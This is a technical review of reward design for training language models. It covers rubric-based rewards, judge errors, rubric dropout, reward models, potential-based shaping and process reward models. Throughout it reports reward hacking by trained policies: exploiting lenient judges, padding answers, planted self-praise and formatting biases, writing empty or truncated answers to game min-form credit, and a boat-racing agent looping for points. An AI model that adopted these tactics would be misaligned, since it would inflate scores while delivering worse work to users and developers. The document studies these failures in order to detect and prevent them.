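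Developers use rubrics for open-ended tasks without an answer key because the alternatives work poorly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) places rubrics between rigid programmatic checks, which need a definite right answer, and a single overall score, which a policy can easily raise through superficial features. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) cites relative gains of up to 31% from training on rubrics instead of direct ratings, measured on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with physician-written rubrics. For research reports, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found that criteria from a generator trained for this purpose worked better as a reward than general criteria written by people or criteria written by GPT-5.

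It is harder to tell how much the leading laboratories rely on rubric rewards. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its own models, V4-Pro won 66% of 527 comparisons with Gemini 3.1 Pro on writing reports in Chinese, and Gemini won 31%. But these results don't show which rewards were used to train either model. The three studies used policies of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and training at the largest laboratories may differ.

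### Separating judge errors from rubric gaps

*Reward hacking* means raising a score without improving the work the score is supposed to measure. To find its source, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field they did one run with the cheap GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded answers on the same rubrics, but its grades were not used as rewards in training.

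Since only the judge differs, they count it as a judge error when the training judge credits a criterion that all three panel members reject. Their *exploitation rate* is the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge credits it now but did not 25 training steps earlier.

| Training judge | Field | Agreement with panel before training | New credits that the panel rejects |
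|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise under the weak judge also appeared with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. It could happen even if the policy doesn't cheat more with every step. If real improvement dwindles while judge errors continue at a steady rate, errors will make up a growing share of the new credits.

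In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.360 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. Training with the weak judge therefore improved the policy, and most of the gain remained. The HealthBench score similarly rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and ended at 0.277, compared with 0.316 for the policy trained with the strong judge.

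The 53,447 rejected credits fell into three groups of roughly equal size: the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a compound requirement, only implied what was required, or covered a related topic instead of the exact claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

A stronger judge can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. To look for such gaps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers by the trained policy and the original model on 500 medical prompts, first with the rubric and then without it. With the rubric, the panel preferred the answer by the policy trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts, but without it, the panel preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%.

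When the panel rated answers without the rubric, its scores for completeness rose by 1.07 on a seven-point scale, but its scores fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. The rubrics help explain this pattern, because about 90% of their weight rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% penalises errors or unwanted content. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Answers that met more of the criteria for including content made more claims and more false claims, although the share of claims that were false showed no relation to these criteria.

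The size of this gap depends partly on the researchers' instructions to the panel. For judging without a rubric, they told the panel to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, and to rate conciseness separately. Other readers might value completeness more. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. With a stronger training judge, the decline in overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4, shrank from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

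Rubrics may have their worst gaps when the right answer is to admit ignorance. *ImpossibleRubrics* tests this with questions that cannot be answered from the available evidence. On these questions, a rubric that lists expected facts would reward a policy for inventing them.

### A diagnostic without labels

The panel requires three calls to expensive models for every criterion, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers, and calculate how probable each answer is under the same policy with and without the rubric. The *self-internalisation gap* is the average of

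(log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, rubric)) / length of y

over these answers. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it. The gap is −0.3. If training raises the second figure to −0.7, the gap shrinks to −0.1, which means that the policy now writes unprompted much of what it would write if it could see the criteria.

Within each run, this gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing mid-training, while the training judge's score did not indicate that training should stop. In the medical runs with that judge, stopping at the gap's peak left the panel score at most 0.13 points below its own peak on a 100-point scale. Stopping at the training judge's peak left it 0.45 to 1.81 points below, so using the gap to decide when to stop improved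 quality only slightly, though it would also have saved computing time.

The diagnostic requires the rubric but no labels or outside judge, and it measures progress only towards what the rubric describes. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking to the end, even though the panel judging without a rubric preferred the original model's answers. A developer can therefore use the diagnostic to catch the effects of judge errors, but not the effects of what the rubric omits.

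### Changing the rubric at every step

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the models' answers to prompts they had not trained on. The medical test used 1,000 difficult HealthBench prompts. The science test used 368 prompts from ResearchQA, which also supplied training prompts, so it involved a milder shift from the training data.

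The score that the stronger judge gave the 8-billion-parameter policy on medical tasks peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science tasks, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

The *overclaim fraction* is the share of all criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. At step 600 in science, the training judge accepted 89.5% of criteria and the stronger judge accepted 46.0%. The overclaim fraction was 43.4%. The opposite disagreement occurred on only 0.1% of criteria, so almost all of the training judge's errors, as measured by the stronger judge, were false acceptances.

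Yang and colleagues suspected that a fixed rubric encourages models to learn shortcuts. For example, a model that always opens with a neat bulleted summary may satisfy "well organised" at every step and on every prompt. Their remedy, *rubric dropout*, removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable, and tests use the full rubric. In the burn example, a vague reference to doctors would earn nothing at any step that dropped the second criterion.

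Their calculation gives some intuition for why this might work. Let dₖ be an answer's weighted lead over its group's average on criterion k. If each criterion drops out with probability f, the expected total lead shrinks by the same factor for every answer, which GRPO's rescaling removes, and the variance of the lead is

f(1 − f) · Σ dₖ²

When f is 0.5, a lead of 1 has a variance of 0.25 if it comes from a single criterion, and 0.025 if it comes from ten criteria that contribute 0.1 each. The policy therefore gets a steadier signal for broad improvement than for a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang and colleagues don't claim to have shown that this happens in training.

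The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600 for the largest policy.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: stronger judge's score | Medicine: overclaim | Science: stronger judge's score | Science: overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline, but even with half the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak. A developer with access to the stronger judge would have done better to stop the ordinary run near step 200, when it scored 67.5%. Dropout is more useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training.

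The medical gains could also be due to chance. Almost every setting had only one training run. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, for which two runs with the same dropout setting scored 23.1% and 26.2%. That 3.1-point difference is larger than the 2-point gain in the table's medical column. The 7-point science gain is harder to attribute to chance.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because a shortcut still earns credit if one copy remains. If three criteria measure the same thing, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only one time in eight, while dropping them as a block removes them half the time. Block dropout raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, again mostly in single runs.

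Other researchers rewrite the criteria as the policy improves, because a criterion that every answer meets no longer affects training. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this in *RARE* and report gains supported by both human and model preferences. In *HarnessRL*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) also adjust the choice of tasks and the guidance given to the policy. They report gains of 2.8 to 3.1 points over the strongest alternatives on a test suite that includes medicine, science and writing.

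### Which biases does training find?

Real judges have many biases at once, and nobody knows in advance when a policy will start exploiting one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this difficulty by planting the bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, computes

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 · b

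where b is 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, polite closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed three-part format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, a set of instructions with requirements that a judge can check. Qwen3.5-27B supplied both the rubric score and the bonus.

The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. It did not discover polite closings on VerInstruct or the fixed format on HealthBench, possibly because answers with those features are rare there. To explain the timing of the exploitation in the other six runs, Wang, Hao and colleagues calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. This is the odds that a successful answer contains the feature, divided by the same odds for an unsuccessful answer. A ratio below 1 means the feature is less common in successful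 answers.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Polite closings | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

They conclude that the policy starts to exploit a bias sooner when the favored feature tends to accompany good answers. This is plausible, since ordinary learning would then make the feature more common, but six runs are weak evidence. With the bonus doubled to 1.0, the fixed format on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio (0.95) than the chosen words on HealthBench (0.87), yet the policy began to exploit the format later, at step 262 compared with step 70 for the words.

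Once training began to exploit a bias, the share of answers with the favored feature usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The fixed format spread more slowly. Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time even when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

A bias that the policy starts exploiting late in training can still do the most damage. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. A developer watching for this shortcut would have thought the first 400 steps of that run looked safe.

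### What if all the judges share a bias?

In each of these studies, the evidence of declining quality comes largely from another language model. Write q for an answer's true quality and c for a bias that all judges share, and let t and g be the separate errors of the training judge and the stronger judge. Their scores are

training judge = q + c + t

stronger judge = q + c + g

The shared bias cancels in the difference between the scores, t − g. A widening difference therefore cannot come from that bias, but a small difference is no evidence that the bias is absent. Suppose quality falls from 0.50 to 0.45 while a shared bias toward long answers adds 0.10. Both scores would then rise to 0.55, with no difference between them. The close match between GPT-OSS-120B and the panel is therefore weak evidence that training with a stronger judge produced better answers.

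Falling scores are more reliable evidence than rising ones. Judges tend to favour the long, structured answers that training produces, and if the stronger judge has this preference too, the true decline is larger than its scores suggest. The decline would be false only if the stronger judge increasingly underrated the policy's later answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison rules out a constant bias but not one that changes with the policy. Some evidence of decline doesn't depend on a judge. Late in the science run without dropout, every answer reached the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

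Wang, Hao and colleagues knew that the bonus from the planted biases had nothing to do with quality, so its rise shows, without relying on a gold judge, that training can exploit a judge's bias. Their estimate of lost quality still depends on the ordinary rubric score. Two of the researchers checked that score by hand at 24 sampled training steps and found an average difference of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

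Mahmoud and colleagues ran a larger check against about 3,200 expert verdicts on single criteria in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives passes and fails equal weight and has a maximum of 100. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, which supports the claim that GPT-4o-mini is the worse judge. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, within the panel members' range, so the expert labels give no general reason to trust the panel over that judge when the panel rejects 15–28% of its new credits. The experts graded answers by older GPT-4 models, so their labels can't be used to tell whether a shared bias grew as the policy changed.

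The experts who compared research plans preferred those from the trained policy, so rubric training can produce work that people value. But that training had a length limit, which kept the policy from gaining by writing ever longer answers, and the researchers kept an early version of the policy. The medical and science studies have no comparable human evaluation of their trained policies.

### What a reward model adds

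A developer worried about judges might prefer to train only on tasks with a *verifier*, which checks the final answer against a known one. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested what developers lose by doing this. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on sets of 5,000 prompts, using PPO with the same main settings, and varied the source of the prompts and the reward. The reward model had 8 billion parameters and never saw a reference answer. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many academic fields, or ordinary chat requests, of which only 4.4% concerned mathematics or statistics.

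| Training prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Many fields, verifier | 77.6% | 12.1% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Many fields, reward model | 78.6% | 11.4% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
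| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

The last two columns are win rates on open-ended requests, where an LLM judge compares the policy's answers with those of a fixed model. Training on chat requests with the reward model scored nearly as well on MATH500 as training with a verifier, and far better on open-ended requests. The pattern held with an 8-billion-parameter policy and with two smaller reward models.

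The mathematics scores come from answer keys, so a bias shared by judges cannot explain them. But the gains may reflect abilities that the base model already had. A quarter of the base model's Arena-Hard answers ran to the length limit, and almost any training could teach it to finish its answers. Yin and colleagues attribute most of the improvement on MATH500 to fewer reasoning errors, but they count degenerate outputs, such as endless repetition, as reasoning errors. Chat training raised the MATH500 score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, only from 43.6% to 47.2%. It still raised that model's Arena-Hard score from 26.0% to 45.9%, compared with 27.2% after verifier training on mathematics.

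The gains on open-ended tasks depend on judges, which may share preferences with the reward model. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same ranking, but the lead over the mathematics verifier on Arena-Hard fell from 15.2 points to 7.7. Length and formatting explain little of the 15.2-point lead, which was still 14.2 points after correcting for both.

These results are compatible with the declines in the rubric studies. Yin and colleagues trained for only 60 rounds of sampling, and open-ended scores were still rising at the end, so training may have stopped before overoptimisation set in. They also combined the two rewards by training first with the verifier on mathematics and then with the reward model on chat requests. This gave 83.2% on MATH500, the best result of any 4-billion-parameter run, and 80.3% on Arena-Hard.

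## Do shaped and step-by-step rewards carry over to new tasks?

The rubric and reward-model experiments scored finished answers. On a long task, one score at the end may give the policy too little to learn from. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to complete a task and gets each one right 80% of the time. Only about 1.2% of its attempts succeed. In 91% of groups of eight attempts, all eight fail and receive zero reward, so an algorithm that compares rewards within the group learns nothing. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this exponential decay in the success rate as steps are added as a central obstacle in training language models to reason. Even when an attempt succeeds, the final score does not show which of the 20 steps deserve the credit.

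Developers therefore add rewards along the way, but an agent can pursue these instead of completing the task. In a well-known example, an agent in a boat-racing game earned points for collecting items as well as for winning. It circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that cannot cause this failure. The developer chooses a function Φ, the *potential*, which assigns a number to every state of the task. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, so Φ could be any model that scores unfinished work. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of the task's own reward, the extra reward

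F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. Over three steps, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and the sum over T steps is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because it does not choose where it starts. If the end state has a potential of zero, the agent's choices have no effect on the total extra reward, so the policies that were best without shaping are still best with it.

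This result holds only if the potential depends on the state and not on the action that led there, and if each state has the same potential when the agent enters it as when it leaves. The shaping term must use the same γ as the task. The potential must be zero whenever an episode ends, including when it ends because of a length limit. In a task that never ends, a bounded potential and a γ below 1 are enough, because the leftover term shrinks towards zero.

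To see how much error in the potential the theorem allows, suppose an agent has three steps to report on a drug's side effects. It can search the trial records, compare them and submit, which earns a reward of 1. Or it can set up a template, fill it with general remarks and submit, which earns 0.3. The potential is badly wrong because it falls as the agent does the research and rises as it fills in the template. The potential is 0 at the start, and the discount factor γ is 1.

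| Step | Research: potential after step | Research: reward | Template: potential after step | Template: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | −8 | −3 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 (end) | 0 | 1 + 8 = 9 | 0 | 0.3 − 9 = −8.7 |
| Total | | 1 | | 0.3 |

The research route still earns 1 and the template route 0.3. If the developer had left the final potential at −8 for the research route and 9 for the template route instead of setting it to zero, the totals would have been −7 and 9.3, and the template route would have earned more.

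An ordinary progress bonus lacks this protection. Suppose an agent earns 1 for submitting a report, plus a bonus of 0.2 whenever it turns an empty page into a draft. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, writing a draft and submitting it gives a return of 0.2 + 0.99 = 1.19. Writing a draft, deleting it and writing it again forever gives 0.2 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 10, so the best policy never submits. If the bonus instead comes from a potential of 0.2 for a draft and 0 for an empty page, writing earns 0.198 and deleting earns −0.2, so one round of writing and deleting adds 0.198 − 0.99 · 0.2 = 0 to the return.

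### What the theorem means for new tasks

A learned potential will often be wrong on tasks unlike its training data. If the developer uses it in the form above, these errors can slow learning but cannot change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for any extra reward without this form, there is a task where adding it changes the best policy. A bonus that was harmless on the old tasks may therefore do harm on a new one.

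Most learned step rewards lack the protection because the policy receives each step's score instead of the change in a potential. If a process reward model gives 0.9 to each sound step and the policy's reward is the sum, each extra sound step adds 0.9, useful or not. Liu and colleagues report that policies trained this way pad their solutions with correct but unnecessary steps. One remedy in their survey, the Delta mechanism, rewards the difference between the scores of adjacent steps. The sum of these differences depends only on the first and last scores, so a long series of good-looking steps no longer adds up to a large total.

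The theorem applies to the best possible policy, and a real training run may stop long before reaching it. In the example, the research route is 10 points behind after one step and 17 after two. An algorithm that has not yet learned the third step's reward will favour the template. If training is limited, a bad potential can therefore produce a worse policy than no shaping.

A good potential does not always help. If γ is 1 and the algorithm uses only the total reward of each answer, as in the usual form of GRPO, shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the total reward of every answer to a prompt, and subtracting the group's average removes it. Shaping can speed up learning only if the algorithm assigns credit to individual steps.

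The theorem also takes the task's own reward as given. Its guarantee is strong when that reward comes from an answer key or a test. In open-ended work, the final reward often comes from a judge, and the best policy that shaping preserves may be one that produces whatever the judge overrates.

### Harder problems and other models' steps

ProcessBench, a mathematics benchmark, tests whether process reward models can find the first wrong step in a solution, or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b), of the accuracy on solutions with an error (a) and the accuracy on flawless solutions (b), so an evaluator that marks every solution as flawless scores zero. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, compared many evaluators on ProcessBench's four sets of problems. The first two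 are the usual sources of training problems, and the last two are much harder.

| Evaluator | GSM8K (grade school) | MATH (up to university) | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |

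Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to distribution shift, but some of it must come from difficulty. GPT-4o, a general model rather than a specialised step scorer, lost 26 points between the first set and the last, and the Qwen model lost 24. Skywork's loss of 50 points is harder to explain by difficulty alone. Its errors would also be especially harmful in training, because it would penalise most correct solutions on OlympiadBench. It passed only 32% of flawless solutions there, compared with 83% on grade-school problems.

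Zhu and colleagues address this by retrieving similar questions and steps, with their labels, and showing them to the evaluator before it judges. This raised the average F1 score from 59.9 to 65.8. The gain was largest on the easiest set, GSM8K, at 9.0 points, compared with 6.4 on Omni-MATH. This is probably because the evaluator was trained on MATH problems, while the pool of examples also covered GSM8K. Retrieval seems to help most when the pool contains close matches, and it would have none for an entirely new kind of task.

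Even familiar problems can be solved with unfamiliar steps. Zhu and colleagues show three models solving the same problem differently. One analyses the numbers, another sets up equations, and a small one tries out cases. An evaluator trained on one style may misjudge the others. However, Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, found that a step scorer can remain useful across such a change. They trained one on solutions by Llama and Qwen models and used it to choose among 128 solutions by models from other families. On MATH500, Gemma2-2B's accuracy rose from 20.2% with a single answer to 38.0%. Phi-3-mini's rose from 37.8% to 57.2%, compared with 51.6% for taking the most common answer. Sun and colleagues did not run the same test on the Llama and Qwen models, so the results don't show how much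 the change of family lowered accuracy.

Sun and colleagues also explain why automatic step labels are unreliable. The usual method has a language model continue from a step several times, and accepts the step if any continuation reaches the right answer. But a capable model sometimes corrects an earlier mistake, so a wrong step passes. To avoid this, they divide the chance of success after the step by the chance before any step, and reject the step if the ratio is 0.5 or lower.

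A step scorer can still be useful after it loses the ability to locate errors. In the easy-to-hard experiments that Liu and colleagues review, voting weighted by step scorers trained on easier mathematics beat plain majority voting on harder problems by 8 to 10%. A policy trained with such a scorer reached 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for supervised training on the full dataset.

ProcessBench scores are also only loosely connected to best-of-N results. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) used several step scorers to pick the best of eight solutions by a strong mathematics model. Five of these scorers also appear in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, where their average F1 scores range from 26.6 to 56.5. Yet the accuracy of the solutions they picked ranged only from 60.0% to 60.8%, while a perfect selector would have reached 69.1%. A developer could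 not have used the ProcessBench scores to choose among these five scorers for best-of-N selection.

### Subjects far from mathematics

Liu and colleagues cite evidence that a step scorer trained on mathematics still works fairly well in physics and chemistry but much less well in psychology and history. *ContextPRM* (2025) used MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, to measure how much different step scorers improved on majority voting in nine subjects far from mathematics, including law, history and philosophy. Scorers focused on mathematics improved accuracy by 0.5 points. VersaPRM, which was trained on many subjects, improved it by 2.2 points, and ContextPRM's own scorer improved it by 6.5.

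The new scorer trained on VersaPRM's solutions, but with different labels and inputs. It sees the question and two consecutive steps, and judges whether the second step follows sensibly from the first. The idea is that sound transitions are more alike across subjects than correct facts are. Changing only the labels or only the inputs gained about half a point over VersaPRM, so the benefit came from combining the two changes. Within mathematics, the new scorer was 2.2% less accurate. Its training data covered the test subjects, so the 6.5-point gain is weak evidence about unseen subjects. A version trained on a single non-mathematical subject also beat VersaPRM, which is better evidence of transfer.

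Scoring steps may not be the best approach outside mathematics. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, trained four kinds of evaluator on the same base models. Two scored each step and two scored the whole solution, and in each pair one output only numbers while the other wrote out its reasoning. In mathematics, with human step labels, the number-only step scorer beat the number-only whole-solution scorer. Across the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, the two were about equal. The reasoning evaluator that scored whole solutions did best overall, and the one that scored steps did worst.

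Lee and colleagues give two explanations, the first of which is solution length. If an evaluator wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps and fails a solution when it rejects any step, a flawless 10-step solution passes 82% of the time and a flawless 50-step solution only 36%. They also prove that, under assumptions about how errors vary between steps, a step scorer's expected squared error, on a log scale, grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. The bound for evaluators of whole solutions does not depend on length.

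Step scorers usually learn to treat everything after the first error as wrong, but 15.3% of the ProcessBench solutions contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. Step scorers did particularly badly on these solutions, and larger scorers did worse than smaller ones. This weakness matters for long agent tasks, where a good agent often tries something, sees it fail and changes course.

The second explanation is errors in the step labels. Experts in law or medicine are expensive, so a language model labelled the steps in MMLU-Pro. When Lee and colleagues deliberately corrupted human step labels in mathematics, the accuracy of the number-only step scorer dropped sharply. The reasoning step scorer withstood the noise, but it had trained on shorter solutions than it later had to judge. Its training examples were written critiques, kept only if they agreed with the step labels, and critiques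 of long solutions rarely did. It gained least in the subjects where the difference in length was largest.

All these questions have a known answer, so labeling whole solutions took no extra work and the labels were exact. An open-ended report has no such label, so the advantage of scoring whole solutions might be smaller there.

### Training a policy on step scores

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained a 3-billion-parameter agent to play ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The agent has 30 actions per game, and the game itself determines whether it succeeded. Choudhury labeled each action with the average final result of all recorded runs in which the agent had taken that action in that situation. A process reward model learned to predict these averages, and the agent then trained to raise its scores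 from that model. After three rounds, each with new runs and a retrained reward model, success on games outside the training distribution had risen from 64.9% to 88.1%. Those games involve the same six kinds of task as the training games, so the shift was moderate, but the improvement is in real task success rather than a judge's opinion.

Training too long against one reward model reversed the gains. With a model trained on 10,000 runs, success peaked at 82% and then fell to 70% after about 400 steps, while the process reward on validation data kept rising. The gold-model experiments showed the same pattern, except that the better measure here is the outcome of the game. Choudhury also trained several reward models on different parts of the data, but their scores all rose together and did not reveal the decline.

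Another experiment brought in a reference policy, an existing agent that succeeded 65% of the time. The new target for the reward model was

(1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where Q is the original target, r the game's reward, and V the reference agent's expected result from a given state. The expression in brackets is the game's reward plus potential-based shaping, with V as the potential. The theorem does not apply, however, because the agent maximises this score separately at each turn, and later terms never cancel earlier ones. At α = 1, the method amounts to imitation learning.

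The reference term still helped. Without it, an agent that started at about 64% success fell to 32% before recovering. With α at 0.5, success climbed steadily to 82%, well above the reference agent's level. Some of the benefit probably came from extra data, since V was based on 70,000 runs of the reference agent and Q on only 10,000.

### Using the worst step instead of the sum

In mathematics, a popular remedy for padding is *min-form credit assignment*, introduced by Cheng and colleagues in a method called PURE. It values a solution from any point by the lowest score among the remaining steps instead of their sum. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the sum is 2.0 and the minimum is 0.2. Adding ten trivial steps that each score 0.9 raises the sum to 11.0 but leaves the minimum at 0.2, so padding no longer helps. Yang, Jiang and colleagues report that Cheng and colleagues identified summing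 as a main cause of this kind of reward hacking and substantially reduced it by using the minimum.

Scoring a solution by its lowest step score creates the opposite incentive, which is to stop early. If the steps of a good solution score 0.95, 0.9 and 0.85, the whole solution earns 0.85, but stopping after the first step earns 0.95.

Gadetsky and colleagues used min-form credit in all their training runs, and several ended in this kind of failure. They compared two step scorers built on the same 14-billion-parameter model and trained on the same solutions. The supervised scorer learned from human labels for each step. The unsupervised scorer learned without labels, from the probabilities that the base model assigned to "correct" and "incorrect" marks when given a batch of solutions together. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks after training with rewards from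 each scorer or from an answer key.

| Policy | Answer key | Supervised step scorer | Unsupervised step scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8%; collapsed after several hundred iterations | 47.3%; no collapse |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | collapsed within 50 iterations | 54.3%; no collapse |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | collapsed at about iteration 30 | 48.6%; collapsed at about iteration 100 |

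Where a run collapsed, the accuracy comes from the last version saved beforehand, so a developer would get that result only by noticing the problem in time. The smallest policy's 4.1-point gain over the answer key is the clearest success. The 0.9-point gain for Qwen2.5-7B could be noise.

Under the supervised scorer, the policies eventually wrote empty or nearly empty answers, which earned about 0.65. Under the unsupervised scorer, Qwen2.5-7B wrote one correct opening step and stopped. When asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it said there were two cases, gave no answer, and earned 0.99. Adding the answer key's reward on 10% of the problems, as Cheng and colleagues recommend, did not reliably help. Under the supervised scorer, the smallest policy collapsed earlier with this added reward than without it.

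The difference between the two scorers seems to come from their labels. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third scorer in the same way as the supervised one, but on labels produced by the unsupervised one. With this scorer, Qwen2.5-7B no longer wrote empty answers and instead learned to put a complete solution into a single long step, which is a much less harmful way to exploit the minimum. The test used only one policy and does not explain what makes the human labels easier to exploit. All the training problems were mathematical, so the comparison tests the scorers on new answers but not on new subjects.

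Liu and colleagues describe other designs that use step scores only to compare answers that have already passed an outcome check, so a wrong answer can never beat a right one by having high-scoring steps. PAPO does this for mathematics and Posterior-GRPO for code. In the PAPO experiments, training on step scores alone led to reward hacking and collapse. But these designs need a reliable outcome check, which most open-ended tasks lack.

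### Robots on unseen tasks

A robot may make hundreds of small movements before anyone can tell whether it has put a cup on a shelf, so dense rewards are attractive in robotics too. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) showed a general vision-language model the frames of a robot video and asked how complete the task was in each one. They shuffled the frames so that the model couldn't simply raise its estimate from one frame to the next. The model gave useful estimates of progress across more than 300 real-world tasks without training on robot data. However, tracking progress in demonstrations is easier than scoring a policy that trains against the estimates.

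In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained policies using a reward model learned from a small set of demonstrations with written instructions. They played parts of the videos backwards so that the training data also included examples of progress being lost. On new variations of the tasks, for which the robots had no demonstrations, their method performed about twice as well as the alternatives in simulation and improved the policies of a real two-armed robot about fivefold. The learned dense reward clearly worked on unseen tasks, although the new tasks resembled the old ones.

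The shaping theorem suggests that such progress scores are safer to use when the robot is rewarded for the change in progress, on top of a reward for finishing. If it instead receives the score at every moment, a robot holding a cup just above the shelf at a progress of 0.9 gets 0.9 each time, so waiting can be worth more than finishing. Rewarding only the change removes this incentive because progress doesn't change while the robot waits.

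## How can one tell that an evaluator has stopped working?

A developer running an evaluator sees prompts, answers and scores. Afrin and Shihab proved that these alone are not enough to determine whether the scores are still right. The developer can still use them to get a warning with little effort, and then check it against human labels.

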